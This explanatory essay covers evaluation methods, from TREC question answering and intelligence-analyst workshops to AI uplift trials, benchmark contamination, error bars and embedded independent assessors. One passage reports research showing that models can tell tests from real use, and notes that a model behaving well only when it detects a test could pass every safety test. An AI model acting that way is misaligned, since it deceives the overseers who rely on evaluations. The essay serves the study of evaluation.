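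Here rᵢ is the rating for factor i and wᵢ is the number of pairs in which the analyst chose it. Suppose an analyst rates mental demand 80 out of 100 with weight 5, time pressure 60 with weight 4, effort 70 with weight 3, performance 40 with weight 2, frustration 50 with weight 1, and physical demand 10 with weight 0. The workload is 980/15, or about 65. A plain average of the ratings would be about 52, because it would count physical demand as much as each of the other factors.

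The researchers judged the reports by cross-evaluation, in which analysts assess one another's work. At the end of each block, every analyst read the reports on both scenarios and rated them from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as whether they covered the important points, left out irrelevant material and read clearly. The analysts then sorted the reports from best to worst. Because each scenario had reports written with all four systems, the researchers could compare the systems without an answer key. However, none of the seven criteria was accuracy, so a clear, well-organised report containing a false statement could have come first if the analysts didn't notice the mistake.

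Kelly and colleagues reported how well each measure worked:

| Measure | Usefulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires about the task and the system | Told systems apart on a wide range of qualities | Low, though analysts tired of repeating them |
| NASA Task Load Index | Sensitive to differences in workload | Low |
| Cross-evaluation | Sensitive and reliable for the quality of reports | About 8% of the analysts' time, and some statistical skill |
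| Interviews and focus groups | Gave developers the most useful advice | High, because of transcription and analysis |
| Each system's own logs | Answered questions that other measures couldn't | High, and seldom reusable |
| Glass Box, which recorded all activity on the computer | Gave detail at many levels | Cheap to collect, but usually too expensive to analyse |
| Short status questions every half hour | Somewhat effective, but hard to analyse | Low |
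| A window with smiling and frowning faces to click | Not effective | Low |

By 2009 the researchers had analysed three of the questionnaires more closely. All three distinguished between the systems, and the task questionnaire was the most sensitive. But people can agree on which system they prefer without having done better work on it. Cross-evaluation was the only measure in the table that assessed the reports directly.

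### Glass Box

Glass Box came from NIMD, the program that developed tools to help analysts form hypotheses and avoid surprise. *Instrumenting the Intelligence Analysis Process* (Hampson and Cowley, 2005) reports that it stored keystrokes, searches, copied text, each version of a document and the contents of every web page an analyst visited. It also took a screenshot about once a second. Analysts could pause it, and they added notes about meetings and ideas that the software couldn't detect.

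Between July and December 2004, four analysts worked with Glass Box running for three five-week cycles. They received 60 assignments and wrote 72 reports, sometimes with five assignments open at once. The developers had added a way to switch quickly between tasks because they expected analysts working on one task to find information useful for another. But the analysts rarely switched. They finished the most urgent task before starting the next, and when a short assignment arrived, they stopped work on the long one altogether. All four worked this way, though four people are too few to represent the profession.

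In the third cycle, the analysts worked without NIMD's tools to give evaluators a baseline for later cycles. This before-and-after comparison is weaker than a rotation, because the analysts gain practice and the tasks change. In the fourth cycle, for example, the analysts learned structured methods, such as setting out rival hypotheses, and then repeated an assignment they had already done. Two of the three analysts interviewed afterwards had revised their conclusions. A second look alone might have had the same effect, but nobody repeated an assignment without the training.

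NIST's evaluators also worried that it would be hard to see in the recordings when analysts were applying the training, because the analysts had already been using parts of these methods by instinct. NIST found Glass Box much better than video for capturing work on the computer, but poor for capturing conversations and thinking away from the computer. *Metrics and Methodologies for Evaluating Technologies for Intelligence Analysts* (Morse, Steves and Scholtz, 2006) adds that NIMD's software was at a very early stage and that some of its inventors were new to evaluation.

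### Three minutes with an assessor

A two-week workshop is a lot to organise. In 2006 TREC tried much less interaction, in the task where an assessor spent three minutes on a form from each team. The organisers, including Kelly, again rotated the order of the forms so that each came early and late about equally often.

In the eleven comparisons that Dang and colleagues report, scores rose by an average of only about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the assessors replied. The University of Maryland's simple baseline gained 0.027 with a form that listed sentences and asked which were relevant, and only three comparisons showed a larger gain. Teams at that year's conference asked for longer, live sessions, which the organisers planned for 2007. The task also measured the system's revised answer, which nobody used to write anything, so it couldn't show whether a person would have done better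 work with it.

### Uplift in biology

An uplift study is an experiment comparing what people achieve with and without an AI system. In safety evaluation, the usual worry is that a model could help a novice do something dangerous that once required an expert. The control group normally has the internet but no language model, since a novice could already use a search engine.

The early studies were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several (CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). In 2024, one study compared 15 red-team groups and another tested 30 experts, and neither found a significant effect. Two laboratory studies from 2025 had eight and ten participants.

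*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a far larger trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks relevant to biosecurity. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

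The main measure was whether a participant completed a sequence of three of these tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), and five without them (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. If one more person with a language model had finished, the ratio would have been 0.99.

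The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with language models also tended to get further through each task. The results suggest that models of that time gave modest help at most, but they don't establish that the models gave none.

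*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) used the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to trace the result to faulty plans. It had first seemed to show that novices lacked hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language model group as having passed one task's planning step, which could be done entirely on a computer. Only 12 of them went on to complete the task. But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and just 29 were using a workable plan in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than the 12 in 56 (21%) implied by the original count.

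Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Nobody can know whether they would have succeeded with a correct plan. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, which is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current systems.

Studies done entirely on computers have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

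This result doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because people can answer questions correctly and still fail at an experiment. The written and multiple-choice results also come from only ten of the 57 participants, who alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 typically did one programming task each. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them, so testing only the models would have overstated what these novices could achieve. That gap may close as people learn to use models better, even if the models don't change.

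Small trials continue, such as one described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices wrote plans for a hazardous biological task with help from either the company's new Beam model or another model, Kimi K3. Plans written with Beam scored lower, but Reflection states that the difference is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

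Because Reflection used Kimi K3 as the baseline, its comparison estimates how much Beam's release would add to the help people can get from that model. It can't measure how much either model helps on its own, so the uplift could be zero even if both models were very dangerous.

### Software developers and the vanishing control group

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

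Experienced people who had just done the work were wrong about the direction of the effect, so users' answers on a questionnaire are poor evidence that a tool saved them time. The AQUAINT workshop's questionnaires may still have ranked the systems correctly, since people could overrate all the systems by a similar amount.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

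| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 people) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning (10 people) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new (47 people) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

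A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which AI helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial measures a saving of only about 14%.

One participant in the first trial had already held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as the participant explained in a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. Because the trial allowed AI for a random half of the tasks that developers submitted, its result is still a fair estimate for those tasks, but it may not hold for the rest of their work.

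Surveys are cheaper and don't require anyone to give up AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates from 349 technical workers were that AI made them 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of value. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed responded, so the survey has a selection problem too.

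METR's newest experiment compares people using two different AI models, rather than people working with and without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, researchers randomly assigned people to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

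Participants in this design can't withhold tasks, and nobody has to work without AI. However, the 1.8 figure applies to a single task and only compares two models, so it doesn't estimate how much either model adds to an unaided person's work. METR's earlier trials were more realistic because they used developers' own projects, but the developers could choose which tasks to submit.

### Resemblance, and lessons learned twice

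Both the analyst workshops and the uplift studies often use ordinary web search as a baseline. Hong and colleagues also gave their participants the NASA workload questionnaire, as the workshops did, but it is a standard instrument that both could have taken from elsewhere. Hong and colleagues relied on NIST only for a public source of random numbers, which they used to assign people to groups.

No citation or shared researcher appears to connect the older evaluations with the uplift trials, so they are linked only by resemblance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes 33 recommendations for uplift trials and lists software engineering, economics, medicine and psychology as their sources, but not intelligence research. The older evaluations' influence on one another is documented, since Kelly worked on the HITIQA workshops, the two-week workshop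 and the interactive TREC task.

Kelly and colleagues had warned in 2006 about participants who select themselves. Their eight analysts were reservists who had been the first to answer an e-mail, and the researchers advised other evaluators to work hard at recruiting typical users. The reservists used all four systems, so their eagerness didn't necessarily favour any one of them. Self-selection did more damage to METR's study, which lost the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most, and this lowered its estimate of the benefit.

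Evaluators have also had to relearn the importance of training time. The HITIQA team trained the analysts for a day and tested them before measuring anything, and the two-week workshop also included a skills check. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of general training in using language models before 156 hours of laboratory sessions. They later suspected that this was too little training, because 40% of the language model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More training would show what a capable user could do, which a cautious safety evaluator needs to know, but it would also make the participants less like untrained novices. Evaluators therefore have to decide which kind of user they are trying to measure.

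Judging the work still takes a lot of time. Cross-evaluation used 8% of the analysts' time at the two-week workshop. Most uplift studies avoid this work by choosing results that an instrument or a clock can measure, but that leaves out some of what matters. Several of METR's developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they did, differed depending on whether they could use AI, which a comparison of times doesn't capture. In the laboratory trial, counting requests for materials was quicker than reading notebooks, but it nearly doubled the number of people who seemed to have a workable plan.

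## Keeping tests blind and reading the scores

Even a good measure misleads if a system's builders have seen the test, or if readers mistake a chance gap between two scores for a real one. Who runs the test also matters, because people with an interest in the result may choose the questions, the conditions or the scores they publish.

### TREC's rules

TREC's question answering track used new questions every year. In 2005, as Voorhees and Dang describe, teams had one week after receiving the questions to return answers, which their systems had to produce without human help. Systems also had to process the questions about each target in order, without looking ahead. Otherwise a system asked to name the first Imam of Shiite Islam could have learned from a later question that he had some relationship to the Prophet Mohammad. NIST's assessors wrote the questions and judged the answers.

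The rule against human help depended partly on trust, because teams ran their systems on their own computers and NIST couldn't watch them during the week. TrojAI later avoided this problem by having NIST run the teams' detection software. That would have been harder in 2005, when many question answering systems relied on searching the live web.

### Why a used test was hard to reuse

Researchers can reuse a test of document search for years because each document has a number, which a program can use to look up whether an assessor judged the document relevant. A question answering system returns a piece of text instead, and NIST explains that two systems seldom return exactly the same text. A program can't easily determine whether the difference affects the answer's correctness.

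NIST offered a partial solution called answer patterns, which describe the text that a correct answer should contain. For the question about the river known as Big Muddy, a pattern might accept anything with "Mississippi" in it. It would also accept "the state of Mississippi", and it could reject a correct answer if nobody had anticipated its wording. Patterns also can't detect an unsupported answer. From 2000, NIST had reported a strict score that counted such answers as wrong and a lenient score that counted them as right, but with patterns the two scores are the same.

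Keeping a list of good documents didn't solve the problem either. For 50 of the questions from 2005, assessors read a pool of about 717 documents per question and found an average of 31.5 that contained an answer, far more than the main test had identified. A new system could therefore cite a document that contained an answer but was missing from the main test's records. Voorhees concluded that neither the original task nor the 2002 version had produced a test that researchers could accurately reuse without more human judging.

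Many current benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or programming tasks that a computer can mark, so anyone can repeat them cheaply. But the same questions then stay in use for years, and developers get to know them well. TREC used a new set of questions each year, which cost more per use but meant that no team had seen them before.

### How much the assessors disagreed

In 2002 three assessors independently judged each of 15,948 different responses, and Voorhees found that they disagreed on 1,886, or 11.8%. The rate was this low because most responses were obviously wrong. The assessors disagreed on about half of the 3,725 responses that at least one of them judged to be something other than "wrong".

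About a third of the disagreements were over whether an answer was right or inexact. When asked who was married to Tom Cruise, some systems answered "Kidman" and others "actress Nicole Kidman", and assessors differed over whether to accept either. In 1,349 of the 1,886 disagreements Voorhees counted, at least one assessor called the answer right and at least one didn't, which could have affected a score. In the other 537, the assessors differed only over what was wrong with the answer.

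To see whether this changed the results, Voorhees put the three assessors' judgments into three sets and ranked all the runs with each set. She compared these rankings with the official one, which used the judgments NIST had settled on after comparing all three assessors' judgments. She used Kendall's τ, which compares the order of each pair of systems in two rankings.

Suppose the official order is A, B, C, and one assessor's judgments give A, C, B. Two of the three pairs are in the same order in both rankings, but B and C have changed places:

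τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33

The same swap in a ranking of ten systems would affect one pair out of 45, giving a τ of 0.96. So τ is hard to interpret without knowing which systems are in the ranking. Voorhees wrote that no critical value could guarantee a good evaluation, though in practice she accepted anything above 0.9.

The average for 2002 was 0.93, which means about 96.5% of pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. It had been 0.967 in 2001, when systems could offer five answers to each question. A disputed judgment had more effect with only one answer per question.

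Across the three comparisons, 177 pairs of runs changed places. Only four of these pairs had official scores at least 0.05 apart, and none were 0.07 or more apart. One likely reason for this stability is that an assessor's strictness applies to every system. For example, an assessor who rejects "Kidman" lowers the score of every system that gave that answer. Strictness is more likely to change the rankings if one system usually gives surnames and the others give full names.

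TREC needed only a reliable ranking of systems, and Voorhees was explicit that its purpose was comparison. A safety evaluator often has to decide whether one model has crossed a fixed danger threshold. A grader's strictness doesn't cancel out then, because it changes the model's score but not the threshold.

### The smallest difference to trust

Another source of error is the choice of questions, since a different 500 might have favoured a different system. Voorhees estimated how often this would happen by splitting the test:

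1. Draw two sets of questions at random, equal in size and with no question in common.
2. Score every run on both sets.
3. For each pair of runs, check whether the two sets agree on which run is better.
4. Group the pairs by the size of the difference between their scores, and calculate how often the sets disagree in each group.
5. Repeat this ten times for every set size from 1 question to 250.

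The test had 500 questions, so two separate sets could have at most 250 each. Voorhees therefore fitted curves to the results and extended them to 500. If two runs' scores differed by 0.05, another set of 500 questions would reverse their order about 8% of the time. The difference had to reach 0.07 before the reversal rate fell below 5%.

By this standard, the third, fourth and fifth of the ten leading teams were indistinguishable, as were the sixth to tenth, so the ten ranks contained only four distinct levels of performance. The threshold is itself an estimate from extended curves, and Voorhees noted that the estimate could be biased because her repeated draws reused the same 500 questions.

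A 5% error rate also adds up when evaluators compare many systems. Thirty teams make 435 pairs, so if all thirty were equally good, testing each pair at that rate would produce about 22 false differences. For the 2005 test, Voorhees and Dang used a method that keeps the chance of even one false difference to 5%. Teams that share a letter in this table were not significantly different:

| Rank | Team | Score | Groups |
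|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language Computer Corporation | 0.534 | A |
| 2 | National University of Singapore | 0.464 | B |
| 3 | IBM | 0.246 | C |
| 4 | University of Albany | 0.241 | C |
| 5 | National Security Agency | 0.222 | C, D |
| 6 | Fudan University | 0.205 | C, D |
| 7 | MIT | 0.200 | C, D, E |
| 8 | Harbin Institute of Technology | 0.187 | C, D, E, F |
| 9 | University of Sheffield | 0.164 | D, E, F, G |

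The top two teams were clearly ahead, but the next six could have finished in almost any order. The overlapping letters also show why it is risky to treat "not significantly different" as "equal". IBM did significantly better than Sheffield, yet the National Security Agency's result was not significantly different from either.

### Error bars on current benchmarks

An error bar shows how much a score might change with different questions of the same kind. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is:

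standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly two standard errors below the score to two above. If a model gets 90% of 200 questions right, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the interval is about 86% to 94%.

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely if both answer the same questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends comparing them question by question. If b is the number of questions only the first model got right and c is the number only the second got right, then:

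standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the first model gets 180 of 200 questions right and the second gets 172. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 3.2 points, so the four-point lead could easily be luck. But if the first model got 12 questions right that the second missed, and the second got 4 right that the first missed, comparing them question by question gives a standard error of 2.0 points, and the lead just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Voorhees's method had the same advantage, because she scored both runs in a pair on the same questions.

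Researchers often leave such calculations out. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some researchers now have to state on an author checklist, such as the one in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), whether at least their main results have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, and what source of variation the bars represent.

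The checklist allows labeled error bars of one standard error, but these are easy to misread. If two models' bars are equally long and just touch, the gap between the scores is only 1.4 times the gap's standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

### Tuning to the test

According to researchers who met in 2008, teams over-tuned their systems to TREC even though it used new questions each year. Ferrucci and colleagues reported that even teams that kept improving their systems couldn't always maintain their scores from year to year when the task changed. But they gave no figures for the drop, and the test had become harder in at least one year, 2005.

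Evaluators can separate over-tuning from the effect of a harder test by writing new questions that are as hard as the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned about a thousand problems to match a popular public test, and checked that people solved both sets about equally often. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, which is good evidence that those models had learned something specific to the old test. The leading models showed little or no drop.

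Ferrucci and colleagues pointed to RoboCup, a robot football competition that required entrants to publish their code afterwards, as a model for sharing code. They argued that competing without this requirement had held their own field back.

### Contaminated tests

Developers can tune a language model to a test without meaning to, because they train it on huge amounts of web text, which can include the test's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination.

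SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, consists of real bugs from public software projects, and the corrected code is public too. For *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file needed changing. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Some of the gap may exist because the benchmark's projects are well known, and models would be familiar with them even if nobody had built a test from them. Either way, part of a model's score on such a test may come from memory.

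Keeping a test private prevents this only if the developer doesn't have it. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in late 2024. It later emerged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to take its word that it hadn't.

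A current model may also recognise that it is being tested, which was never a concern with TREC's systems. Needham, Edkins and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished the two with a ROC-AUC of 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with a human baseline of 0.92. This matters most in safety evaluation, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test.

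### Many private attempts, one public score

A developer can also improve a score by running a test several times and publishing the best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4.

If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be about 10 points too high on average. With three versions, it will be about 4 points too high. Choosing the best of several versions is normal in development, and some of Meta's versions were probably better than others. But readers can't allow for luck unless they know how many versions were tested. New votes after release would correct the part of the score that came from luck. Several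 of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

TREC teams also submitted more than one run, and the published tables often showed each team's best. In 2005, 30 teams submitted 71 runs, an average of about 2.4 each. The effect was smaller, and readers knew the number of runs.

### Results that depend on the setup

Two evaluators can give the same questions to the same model and get different scores. Many tests now let a model use tools and work through a long task, so the result depends on the software around the model, the time allowed and the computer it uses. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic changed only the computing resources available on a programming test called Terminal-Bench. Scores were 6 percentage points higher with the most generous resources than with the tightest limits. That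 difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on leaderboards, and an error bar based on the number of questions would not account for it.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. The released version scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing, a better setup or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had announced. Both figures could be accurate, but a customer using the released model had more reason to rely on Epoch's.

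A generous setup suits a safety evaluator, who must not miss a dangerous ability, but a buyer wants to know what a model will do in ordinary use. Evaluators can serve both by running the model under more than one set of conditions and publishing those conditions with the scores.

### How IARPA separated teams from evaluators

IARPA paid research teams to compete and had other people score them. In ACE, the government had the final say on the questions and recruited the control group. In TrojAI, NIST held the hidden models. This made it harder for a team to choose an easy test or a weak baseline, which mattered because its funding could depend on the result.

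The separation also allowed a sponsor's own staff to compete. In 2005 a team from the National Security Agency, ARDA's parent agency, entered TREC and came fifth. Because NIST wrote the questions and judged the answers, the other 29 teams had less reason to suspect favouritism.

IARPA's evaluators were independent of the teams but not of the agency itself. IARPA set the targets, paid both the evaluators and the teams, and had an interest in showing that its programs worked. It could also decide what to publish.

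### Developers testing their own models

AI developers run many of the safety tests on their own models, for good reasons. They can test a model months before anyone else has it, examine it at each stage of training, and act at once on a bad result. They also know which setups get the best work from it. But the developer usually chooses the tests and the danger thresholds, and it loses money if a result delays a release.

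In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about the model's use inside the company. An outside review of the report, METR (2026), found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse for the survey to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing response to one question as negative.

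METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including results from its own tests. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. The review improved the argument for the conclusion without changing the conclusion, and Anthropic revised the report in response.

### Government testing institutes

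NIST is again testing other organisations' AI systems, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

A government institute has no model to sell, and its staff can use classified knowledge about weapons that a company may not have. But for these tests it depended on voluntary agreements with the companies. It doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 the US center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that it had run on its own servers.

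Governments also have an interest in how evaluations turn out. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so a finding that Chinese models are worse than American ones suits the department. The finding could still be right, but the department's interest is a reason to publish the questions, settings and error bars so that others can check it.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

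In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors much closer access. The idea is that an assessor who can watch a model during training and talk to staff will notice things missing from a finished report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such assessors can also check whether a company is keeping its safety commitments, but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

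In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

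Those terms are better for the assessors than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether. In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

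| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, on the older terms | The company's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part, but made no redactions |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
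| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came on 5 November and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

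Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it mattered, which they wouldn't have known under a secret agreement. They still can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

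In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to rely on assessors' private judgment. An auditor can verify a claim if there is a settled way to measure it, but no such method exists for telling whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore argues that the evidence itself should be public, so that many researchers can work out what it means. Anthropic replies in its October announcement that some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Both concerns are reasonable, and they apply to different kinds of evidence. Publishing staff survey questions reveals little, for example, while publishing a training method could reveal a lot.

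Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors, unlike METR, have a legal right to be there.

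METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reports in May and again in November, which shows that it is willing to disagree with a company that gives it access. These criticisms can't show what METR would do if a finding threatened a major release, or whether Anthropic would then renew the arrangement.

Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but it also says there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic and its partner Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. METR has received model access and computing tokens from several developers.

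Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives unusually specific details about its funding and conflict-of-interest rules. In 2025 the organisation got 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers, and as of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations. It holds no equity in developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that company's systems. But some of its donors' wealth may depend on the companies it assesses.

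*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the science of evaluation and its independence. EconoTimes reported Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An assessor inside a company can see far more than NIST saw of a TREC system, but few other people can repeat the work. One way to reduce this problem would be to have a second organisation run some of the same tests with its own hidden questions, and to publish both sets of scores with error bars.
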